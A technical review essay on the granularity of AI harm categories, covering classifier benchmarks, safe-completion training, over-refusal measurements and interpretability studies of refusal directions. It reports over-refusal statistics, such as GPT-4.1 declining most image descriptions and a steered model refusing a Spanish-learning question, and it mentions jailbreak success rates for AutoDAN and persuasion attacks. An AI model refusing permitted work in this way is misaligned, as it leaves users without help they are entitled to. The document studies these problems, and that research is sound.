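HaloGuard tested its classifiers on seven public benchmarks of harmful and harmless requests. The main measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ and coverage $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score is high only if both are high. The smaller classifier has 0.8 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen. It averaged 90.9 out of 100, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

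The result can't show that the fine taxonomy was responsible, because HaloGuard also had about 1.23 million training examples, harmless counterparts, a recent base model (Qwen3.5) and examples in 46 languages. No experiment in the report changes only the number of subcategories. A suitable test would train copies of the same model on equal numbers of examples and pairs, generated for one copy from the 29 harmful policies alone, for another from their 380 categories and for a third from all their subcategories.

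The choice of benchmarks may also explain part of the lead. HaloGuard based the style of its synthetic requests on real ones, including some from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and two versions of Aegis. It then used the test portions of the same collections as benchmarks. The small model's largest leads over the best rival were on ToxicChat (7.9 points) and WildGuard (7.0 points). It led by 2.7 points on OpenAI's moderation data, which isn't among the sources HaloGuard lists, and trailed slightly on HarmBench. But familiarity with a benchmark's style doesn't guarantee a lead, since the small model trailed by 4.7 points on the first version of Aegis.

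HaloGuard argues that its true error rate is lower than measured because many benchmark labels are wrong. A review of 1,420 apparent errors attributed 77% of the missed harms to wrong labels. Examples include requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination, which do look harmless. After these corrections, the small model's miss rate falls from 9.5% to 3.1%. But the review used HaloGuard's own constitution as the standard. Under a stricter policy on jokes about men and women, some of these cases would count as real misses, so the corrected figure partly measures how well the classifier follows its own policy.

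Results in other languages provide a rough test of what a fine taxonomy can do alone, and thousands of carefully divided subcategories didn't prevent severe over-blocking. The same constitution applies in every language, yet the small model wrongly flagged 16.2% of safe requests in a group of mostly European languages and 68.5% in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil. HaloGuard attributes this to a shortage of harmful training examples in the Indic languages. But by its own figures, harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 26.7% of the European data, so something else must be involved.

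It is also unclear whether the extra size of the larger classifier mainly reduced over-blocking or the number of missed harms. One table gives this 4-billion-parameter model a false positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, while another gives 3.5% and 9.6%.

### Classifiers that take the policy as input

HaloGuard and Anthropic's classifiers learn a policy during training. Other classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can change what they target by editing a document. In principle, the operator could apply a broad policy and a narrow one to the same requests and compare the results.

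*SafePro* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents on professional work, compared the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard with Qwen3Guard, whose categories are fixed. With a policy written for the benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard identified unsafe instructions much more accurately. SafePro attributes this to the model's adaptable policy and explicit reasoning, though its size may also have helped, since it is more than twice as large as the Qwen3Guard version tested. General-purpose models used as safety judges did better still. SafePro suggests that the specialized classifiers lacked knowledge of the professional fields, and even a very detailed policy may not fully make up for this.

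Training a classifier to detect general harm doesn't seem to teach it to apply a policy it is given. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) found that existing safety classifiers did poorly at judging whether an AI agent had followed a given policy. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for that task reached 90.1% accuracy.

A classifier may ignore the policy and rely on a general idea of harm. *LPG* (2026) tested this by removing the policy from the input of three models. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, and the models labelled almost everything safe, so they had been using the policy. The order of the rules shouldn't matter, but when *LPG* changed it, a small Qwen model kept the same verdict in only about 80% of cases. Letting the model reason before it answered raised this to 89%.

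This sensitivity to order complicates comparisons between policies at different levels of detail. If reordering the rules changes one verdict in five, splitting a rule into ten could change many verdicts for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Few studies seem to have directly measured how accuracy varies with the number or length of policies, although this would be easy to do with this kind of classifier.

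Simple arithmetic gives one reason to expect trouble as rules multiply. Suppose that a classifier blocks a request if it breaks any of $n$ rules, and that each rule wrongly catches a share $p$ of legitimate requests. If the errors are independent, the total rate of over-blocking is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each of 50 rules wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate requests, the classifier would block 4.9% of them. To stay at Anthropic's 0.05%, each rule could wrongly block only about one legitimate request in 100,000. In practice, the total would be lower than the formula gives, because several rules would often catch the same borderline request. A developer would still need to account for the other rules when setting the threshold for each narrow rule.

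A classifier can apply a long policy without reading all of it at once. In *RePolicy* (2026), a classifier for AI agents first receives short, broad descriptions of what each policy covers and picks the relevant ones, up to five at a time. It then receives their full text and uses the details to decide the case. This reduces how much the classifier has to read, but if it picks the wrong policy, it will judge the case by the wrong details. RePolicy therefore measures the choice of policy separately from the final verdict.

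### A broad filter followed by a narrow judgement

Deployed systems often divide the work in a similar way to save computing power. OpenAI, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes the first stage of one of its safeguards as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. A classifier that needs more computing power then examines only the content that the first stage picks out.

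The two stages need different levels of detail because their mistakes have different costs. If the first stage wrongly flags a question about vaccines, the second can still let it through, so the user loses nothing. If the first stage misses a harmful request, the second never gets to examine it. The coverage of the whole system is

$$\text{coverage} = c_1 \times c_2,$$

where $c_1$ is the share of harmful cases that the first stage passes on and $c_2$ is the share of those that the second blocks. A first stage that passes on 99% and a second that blocks 90% of what it receives would together catch about 89%. The developer should therefore make the first target broad enough that it misses almost nothing, and leave the finer distinctions to the second.

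The second stage can greatly narrow what the first stage flags. In Anthropic's production system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of traffic overall, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe flagged.

Anthropic's first stage screens for harmful exchanges rather than for a topic. A topic filter is simpler, and almost any biology question reveals its subject, but an attacker can try to hide the subject. For example, a request that calls a dangerous reagent a food flavoring might pass as a cooking question. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with the separate classifiers, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, possibly because it was reacting partly to scientific subject matter.

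A two-stage system doesn't need a single right level of detail, because "biology" can be a good target for deciding what to examine even when it is far too broad for deciding what to refuse. That broad target burdened users under Claude Fable 5's original safeguards, but in a two-stage system most of the burden is computing time for the developer.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Another approach limits how much detail an answer may contain, instead of deciding which requests to refuse. OpenAI calls this safe completion and used it to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with the older approach using two requests for the same specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter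 one. Its response depended on the apparent purpose of the request, although both answers would have been equally useful to an attacker.

In the new method, one model scores each answer for safety, $s$, and another scores it for helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s.$$

The model gets no credit for a dangerous answer, however helpful, and little for a flat refusal, even though refusing is safe. If a full answer would break the policy, the model does best by giving general information or suggesting a safe alternative.

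OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse any request that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled one that did. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The model can describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but not explain how to steal a particular car. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

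To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They compared the versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, sorted into benign, malicious and dual-use (where the user's purpose was unclear). The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts and by less for the others.

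The gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the scoring scale. A flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2, so a model could gain a whole point without telling the user anything about the subject. The biology results are more informative. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, the two versions were equally safe, and the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

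Human reviewers, who judged safety without OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automatic scores. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. However, the new version gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional unsafe answers were probably less severe.

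This is better evidence than the company reports on classifiers, because only the safety training changed. It shows that a developer can reduce the harm from refusals without finding a better set of categories. The approach makes particular sense for biological weapons, since the danger depends heavily on how specific and usable the instructions are. The refusal method would force the developer to choose between blocking virology and risking a dangerous answer.

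In OpenAI's method, each prompt still belongs to a category, such as privacy or illegal activity, with its own rules about what an answer may contain. The developer also has to decide how much detail is too much. Limiting detail works better for some harms than for others. A vague description of how car thieves work is much less dangerous than a precise one, but a racist joke is still unacceptable when it has little detail.

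### Which categories models over-block

An average over-blocking rate can hide large differences between categories. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) measured these differences in 18 models that can process images. It showed each model an image of a written request and asked the model to "Describe the image." The requests came from 12 of the MLCommons hazard categories, with 100 harmful ones in each. The model didn't have to carry out the request, so *DUAL-Bench* counted a flat refusal as over-refusal.

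Nearly all the model families refused most often when images were about child sexual exploitation or about suicide and self-harm. Weapons, violent crimes and sex-related crimes came next. The GPT-5 family refused about 25% of the time for self-harm, 7% for child sexual exploitation and close to zero for privacy and intellectual property.

Ren and colleagues conclude that models still rely on coarse detection of risky subjects instead of judging intent. That may be right, but developers could also have chosen to be stricter about these subjects. Accepting more wrong blocks makes sense where a miss would be worse, as the worked example on blocking showed. Repeating a sexual request about a child could itself do harm, so some people wouldn't count a refusal to repeat it as a mistake.

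The refusal rate also overstates over-refusal, because it includes answers that decline part of the task but still describe the image and warn about its content. Ren and colleagues count these answers as safe completions. Across the three GPT-5 models, the average refusal rate was 9.5%, of which safe completions made up 7.9 points, so the true rate of over-refusal was about 1.6%. The high figure for self-harm may consist largely of warnings, which are arguably the best response to an image in which someone asks how to hurt themselves.

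GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4% of the harmful images and almost never gave a safe completion, while GPT-5 refused 2.8%. Both models were tested on the same 12 categories, so the difference must come from how OpenAI trained them or from their abilities. This difference is much larger than the differences between categories within the GPT-5 family.

DUAL-Bench can't show whether narrower categories would have helped, because it has only one level of categories and one task. Its harmless images also aren't hard negatives in the usual sense, because Ren and colleagues made them by replacing the dangerous words, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making a cake. Most models described nearly all of these images correctly. This shows that they could read the text, but it doesn't test whether they could recognize a legitimate question about explosives.

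### Separate versions for approved users

A developer can set different boundaries for different users when the danger of a request depends on who is asking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same underlying model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

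An approval process gives the developer information that no classifier can get from a request alone. Dividing virology into narrower topics won't separate a vaccine researcher from an attacker who sends the same question, but the developer can check where an applicant works and what they need the model for.

This can reduce over-blocking even if the boundary for the public doesn't move. In the invented biology example from the start, the broad target wrongly blocked 1,500 of 10,000 legitimate requests. Suppose 1,000 of those came from researchers who qualify for the other version, which would answer them. If these researchers switch, wrong blocks fall from 15% to 5% of legitimate requests, and coverage stays at 95% as long as no attacker gains access. The remaining wrong blocks affect people who have a good reason to ask but no organization to vouch for them, such as students and independent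 researchers.

One model can have two boundaries even if there is a natural level of detail, because both versions could divide biology into the same concepts and differ only in which ones they block.

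## Is harm one direction or many inside a model

Content policies and classifiers define harm from outside the model. If a model's activations already divide harm at some level of detail, a developer could try to use that level instead of choosing one. Research on this began with the coarsest possible answer, a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that they could make chat models refuse more or less often by changing their activations along one direction.

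This left open whether the direction represents harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues used the probable first word of a model's reply to estimate how likely it was to refuse (Gemma's refusals usually start with "I"). They then dropped harmful instructions that the model would probably answer and harmless ones that it would probably refuse. In the remaining data, harm and refusal always went together, so a direction that separated the two groups could represent either or both.

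### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added the missing cases: harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. A chat model receives the user's request inside a template, which adds a few markers after it. Zhao and colleagues compared the activation at the end of the request with the one at the end of the template, just before the model starts to reply.

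| Request | Closest group at the end of the request | Closest group at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, while those at the end of the template grouped by what the model did next. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation, that by the end of the template the model might have misjudged how harmful these requests were.

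A steering experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives evidence that the harmfulness direction is distinct from the refusal direction. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering towards refusal should favour "No", while steering towards harmfulness should favour "Certainly". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

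Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A single direction may therefore describe a model's refusals fairly well but its representation of harm poorly.

Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so a detector based on the harmfulness signal can catch requests that the model fails to refuse. On Qwen2, such a detector correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

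A refusal signal can still help predict refusals without identifying the kind of harm involved. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for keeping models refusing when a setting makes their replies more random. One version uses an activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would normally refuse, and skips a slower check when the prediction is confident.

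### Eleven types of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* extends the comparison to 11 types of refusal. Some involve harm, such as hate speech and help with crime, while others involve requests that are incomplete, need an ability the model lacks, or treat it as a person. For each type, Joad and colleagues calculated the difference between the average for 32 prompts that a model should decline and the average for 32 harmless ones.

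They compared directions by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Activations in Gemma-2 9B have 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a similarity between −0.03 and 0.03. Joad and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as typical for a pair of refusal directions, so the two directions are clearly different but have a lot in common. The full range was −0.06 to 0.92.

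The harmful types were closer together than is typical. The four from SORRY-Bench (hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice) had pairwise scores between 0.73 and 0.92. Even the 0.92 between hate speech and crime reflects a real difference, because when Joad and colleagues recalculated a single type's direction from new samples of prompts, the results usually scored above 0.95 with each other, and about 0.99 for both hate speech and crime.

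A simple model shows what such scores mean. Suppose that each direction is the sum of a part $s$ that all types share and a part $u$ of its own. If the separate parts have equal length and are perpendicular to $s$ and to one another, then

$$\cos = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2+\|u\|^2}.$$

A score of 0.73 means the shared part is about 1.6 times as long as the separate part, and 0.92 means it is about 3.4 times as long.

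Some of that shared part may have nothing to do with harm. Joad and colleagues used the same pool of harmless prompts for nearly every type. If those prompts were shorter than the others, for example, every direction would partly reflect prompt length. The SORRY-Bench types also come from one dataset and may share its style. Their directions scored only 0.51 to 0.73 against a general safety direction from another dataset, WildGuardMix.

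The 11 directions in Gemma's activations form two clusters, which fitted better than three, four or five. One covers refusals on grounds of safety or content policy, and the other covers refusals because the request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The taxonomy of refusal reasons by von Recum and colleagues has much the same division, between what a model should not do and what it cannot do. However, the calculation started from refusal types that people had already defined.

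### Different directions, similar trade-offs

The directions differed, but adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, whichever direction Joad and colleagues added. This is weak evidence that the directions have the same effect, because refusal rates can't differ much when the model refuses almost everything.

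Their results at lower strengths are better evidence. The table compares five directions at the strengths where each caused roughly the same amount of over-refusal.

| Direction learned from | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
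| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| Ambiguous requests | 60 | 98% | 71% |

The directions about harm needed only half the strength, but they didn't give a better trade-off. At a strength of 30, the crime direction caused the model to refuse 66% of harmless prompts, while the direction for treating the model as a person caused it to refuse 38%. An operator could get nearly the same result from either direction by adjusting the strength.

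So adding a "crime" direction makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, not only those about crime. Conditional steering, described earlier, avoids this by using a separate vector to detect the topic. Removing directions is more selective than adding them. In Gemma, a direction learned from one type usually accounted for few of the model's refusals overall.

### How a model refuses

The directions differ more in the wording of the refusals they produce. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on harmful prompts that it already refused, then had a language model classify the reason given in each refusal. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every reply cited the model's limitations. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered this way replies that it is an AI and can't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of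 replies treated the question as unclear.

The directions for hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice all usually produced refusals on the grounds that the request was harmful or unethical. Refusal style therefore separates the broad clusters better than it separates kinds of harm. It is also less consistent across models. On Llama 3, for example, the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced a safety refusal.

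Joad and colleagues checked whether the directions just reflected the topics of the prompts. They rewrote each set of prompts to keep the topic but invite a different type of refusal, then calculated a new direction from each rewritten set. In one case, this raised the number of replies that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites changed the counts of refusal reasons by only four to seven replies, and two had no measurable effect. The type of refusal evidently matters, but these results are weak evidence that it matters much more than topic.

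Khindkar and Povarova found one direction for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The two had a cosine similarity of 0.25, which is an angle of about 75 degrees. They also added a harmfulness direction while Gemma was refusing questions about itself, and measured the change in style by counting words. Words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), compared with 1.13 to 2.16 when they added random directions of the same size. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but gave a different reason.

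The same kind of steering can make a model refuse harmless questions. After Khindkar and Povarova strengthened features associated with harmful requests, Gemma refused to explain how to learn Spanish on the grounds that "learning a language is a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor."

They also tested whether their two directions differed only because of the ordinary questions they used as a baseline. A classifier trained only on harmful requests and questions about the model made no errors separating the two on held-out prompts. Ordinary questions fell roughly halfway between the two groups. But this was an easy test, because they used 10 prompts of each kind to find the directions and the topics were very different.

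### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to explain why different directions have similar effects. For each of 11 types of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that most distinguished refused prompts from answered ones. At the middle of the three layers they studied, 893 features appeared on every list. They concluded that refusals rely on a small shared core, plus a longer tail of features tied to particular styles or subjects.

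The true core may be even smaller. Khindkar and Povarova, who used a dictionary of this size at the same layer, report that about 91 features are active at a time, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that are almost never active and distinguish nothing. If the ranking put these inactive features in the same order each time, they would appear on every list whether or not they had anything to do with refusal.

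The features' labels also depended on which prompts the researchers used. A language model labelled one feature "malware and doxxing requests" based on prompts about crime, but gave the same feature a label about translating or transcribing attached media based on prompts that exceed the model's abilities. A developer who saw only the crime prompts might mistake the feature for a narrow detector of cybercrime.

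A set of directions can also have a structure between one and many. As Khindkar and Povarova summarize their work, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that cause refusal, as well as concept cones of more than one dimension. A cone contains every direction that one can make by adding a few basic vectors in non-negative amounts:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i v_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}.$$

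With two basic vectors, the cone is a flat wedge, and any direction inside it can cause refusal. A developer couldn't use the number of basic vectors to count the kinds of harm the model distinguishes, because each vector need not represent a separate kind, such as fraud or violence.

### Fifty-five probes and one dominant direction

All of these studies used broad types of request. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) used the 55 narrower subcategories of CatQA, such as employment scams and racial hate. They trained a linear probe for each subcategory on Llama 3.1 8B. The vector of each probe's weights gives a direction for that kind of harm.

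They then measured how many dimensions these vectors occupy. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction that captures as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most of what is left, and so on. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the amount captured by direction $i$, the effective rank is

$$K=\min\left\{m:\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2}\ge\tau\right\},$$

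where $n$ is 55 and $\tau$ is the share that the researchers want to capture. With $\tau$ at 95%, the effective rank was one in every layer except the second-to-last. Shah and colleagues conclude that the space of harmfulness is close to a single line.

For that to happen, the 55 vectors must be nearly parallel. If they all had the same length and the same cosine similarity $c$ with one another, the top direction would capture a share

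$$\frac{1+54c}{55},$$

which reaches 95% only when $c$ is about 0.95. The four SORRY-Bench types averaged 0.81, although the model and method were different. It would be surprising if 55 narrow kinds of harm, from tax planning to terrorism, were more alike than four broad ones.

The design of the probes could explain why all 55 learned nearly the same direction. Shah and colleagues trained each one on only ten harmful prompts from CatQA and ten safe prompts from Alpaca. CatQA consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of ordinary instructions, so any probe could do well by telling the two datasets apart. The probes would then learn nearly the same direction even if the model represented each kind of harm separately.

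Other results in the paper support this suspicion. The probes together averaged 65% accuracy on new data, where they had to separate harmful requests from school mathematics problems, compared with 90% on CatQA and Alpaca. Words that strongly activated the probe for employment scams included "say", "top" and "stopped". When Shah and colleagues grouped the 55 vectors by similarity, the groups matched CatQA's 11 categories no better than chance.

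They also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes' average accuracy was about 87%, compared with 90% before. The new probes should have failed if harm occupied only one direction, so a low effective rank for the probes' weights doesn't mean that the model stores harm in only one direction.

But the success of the new probes doesn't show that the model uses a second direction either. Twenty short prompts contain far fewer tokens than the 4,096 numbers in each activation, so many different directions could separate the two groups. The new probes also had the same baseline, and they could have picked up another difference between the datasets.

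The dominant direction still affects behaviour in at least one model. Steering Llama away from it reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. On Qwen2, AutoDAN succeeded every time, with or without steering.

### What is left after removing general harm

Park and colleagues avoid most of the baseline problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the harmless prompt asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. The prompts in each pair closely match in topic and sentence form, so subtracting one group's average from the other's should cancel much of what is unrelated to harm.

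They made 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories and another 100 drawn about evenly from all of them. The activations came from the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues had found harmfulness. This gave a harm vector $v_c$ for each category and a general harm vector $v_g$. They then removed the general part from each category's vector:

$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c\cdot\hat v_g)\,\hat v_g,$$

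where $\hat v_g$ is $v_g$ rescaled to length one. They call the result a category residual. If general harm pointed east and the vector for fraud went three kilometres east and one kilometre north, the residual for fraud would be the one kilometre north.

Park and colleagues tested whether adding a residual to a harmless request makes it seem harmful, which should not happen if only general harm matters. They used 100 ordinary instructions in Gemma-2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the same "Certainly" or "No" question as Zhao and colleagues. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five, including fraud, malware and financial advice, had little effect.

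The models agreed closely on this order but less closely on which residuals caused refusals:

| Pair of models | Rank correlation, harm judgements | Rank correlation, refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

In Qwen, the same residual could affect harm judgements and refusals very differently. The residual for hate raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1.0% of instructions, while the residual for illegal activity raised harm judgements by just 5.1 points and caused refusals on 7.1%. One possible explanation is that the models learned about harm from similar text, while each developer trained refusal in its own way.

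Models from three companies agreed on the order of CatQA's categories, which is the closest result here to the convergence test. But Park and colleagues gave every model the same 11 categories, so the result doesn't test where to draw the boundaries. The models could agree on the order even if a list of six or 30 categories would have fitted them better.

The order also depends on which categories are on the list. The general vector is roughly the average of the 11 category vectors, so the residuals nearly cancel out:

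$$\sum_c \tilde v_c = \sum_c v_c - \Big(\sum_c v_c\cdot\hat v_g\Big)\hat v_g \approx 11v_g - 11v_g = 0.$$

A residual therefore represents how a category differs from the average harm on the list. Adding the hate residual moves the model towards hate and away from some of the other categories. If CatQA had ten categories of fraud and one of hate, the average would move towards fraud and every residual would change, so the weak result for fraud doesn't show that models lack a specific concept of it.

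These experiments also don't show how much of each category's vector is specific to it. Park and colleagues rescaled all the residuals to the same length before steering, so they steered as strongly for a category that was almost entirely general harm as for one that was mostly distinct.

They also found that general harm can return after they remove it. A residual is perpendicular to general harm at the layer where they add it, but most residuals made later layers more similar to general harm than random perpendicular directions did. The later layers evidently turn some specific signals into general ones. This illustrates a point Khindkar and Povarova take from Wollschläger and colleagues, that perpendicular directions need not have independent effects.

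A model can therefore have many harm signals in one layer and something closer to a single signal in another, so a researcher who studies only one layer could get either answer, depending on the layer.

### Safety regions in the parameters

A model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same from prompt to prompt, unlike its activations. Several research groups have looked for "safety regions", sets of parameters that are especially important for safe behaviour. If one mechanism handled all harmful requests, searches using data about different harms should find the same region.

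Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four methods of finding such regions. They applied each method to ten datasets and divided the number of parameters (or larger components) that all the regions shared by the number that appeared in any of them:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|S_1\cap\dots\cap S_{10}|}{|S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{10}|}.$$

Identical regions would score 1. The method that scores single parameters gave 0.28 to 0.72, depending on the model, the number of parameters in the region and which of two scoring rules Li and colleagues used. A method that scores rows and columns of parameters gave 0.48 to 0.62. The scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 when Li and colleagues left out parameters that also mattered for ordinary requests. A method based on small add-on weights gave only 0.01 on one model. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce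 the results of the method that looks for whole layers.

They conclude that current methods don't find a stable region independent of the data. That seems right, but a score across ten datasets may understate the overlap. If a share $s$ of each region belongs to a common core and the rest is different for every dataset, the score is $s/(s+10(1-s))$. Regions with 80% of their parameters in common would score only 0.29.

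The datasets in this test each covered many kinds of harm. When Li and colleagues used one category per dataset, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking, the overlap varied more from pair to pair. With the single-parameter method, regions overlapped more when the categories were closer in meaning (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). The relationship was weaker with the method based on rows and columns (0.12 to 0.28). With at least one method, kinds of harm seem to differ by degrees, as they did in the refusal experiments where distance in meaning mattered.

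### Which levels have support

The broadest division, between requests a model should not fulfil and those it cannot, has the clearest support. It appears in the directions and in the style of refusals, and people drew it independently. But it separates reasons for refusing rather than kinds of harm.

Treating harm as a single direction works well for some purposes. The four SORRY-Bench directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with one another, so each would have a similarity of about 0.93 with their average. A detector that used only this average direction would keep about 93% of the distance between typical harmful and typical harmless prompts, which could be enough for the first stage of a two-stage safeguard. The harmless prompts in that comparison were ordinary ones, so it provides little evidence about hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

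The evidence partly supports dividing harm into CatQA's 11 categories. Some categories clearly carry a signal beyond general harm, and the same ones do in three models, but nobody has shown that this level fits better than coarser or finer ones. The probes don't provide reliable evidence for or against the 55 subcategories.

Park and colleagues' method could test that finer level. A researcher could remove the general harm vector and the category's vector from the vector for a subcategory such as phishing, then check whether the remainder still changed a model's judgements. If the remainder had an effect for phishing but not for the subcategories of self-harm, the right level would differ between harms. The test would probably need more than the existing 20 matched pairs for each subcategory, because Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts of each kind to get stable directions.

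## Do feature dictionaries of different sizes find the same concepts

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their features without labels, so those features might show how a model divides up harm or any other subject. The researcher's choice of dictionary size would matter little if larger dictionaries contained the same concepts as smaller ones, plus some extras. But if dictionaries of different sizes divide the same material differently, the level of detail comes from the researcher rather than the model.

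### How dictionary size limits the features

An SAE's encoder computes the strengths $z_1,\dots,z_m$ of its $m$ features from an activation $h$, and its decoder uses them to approximate $h$:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+c),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i\,d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets $W$, $c$, $b$ and the directions to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

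The left-hand term is the approximation error, and the right-hand term, weighted by $\lambda$, is an L1 penalty, which discourages using many features. Each direction has length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each activation.

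A TopK dictionary of $m$ features uses at most $k$ of them for each activation, so the average feature is active on at most $k/m$ of activations. If $k$ is 64, that is 6.3% in a dictionary of 1,024 features and 0.1% in one of 65,536, so the average feature in a large dictionary has to be narrow. But the average would fall whether training replaced broad features with narrow ones or kept the broad features and added narrow ones. Most of the disagreement about natural units is about which of these happens.

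### Features that split

The best-known example of replacement comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a single-layer language model using dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 features. One feature in a small dictionary responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it. One responded to letters in base64 text, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary characters (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

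Those look like real subdivisions, but features can also split where there is nothing narrower to find. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and one of them gives the other a book. Some properties of these sentences, such as which name comes first, have only two possible values, yet the SAEs tended to learn far more than two features for them, most with no clear meaning. They got the same result in simple artificial models. Splitting alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has narrower concepts.

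### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues argue that natural units would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. To test completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and used two existing ones for Gemma 2 2B.

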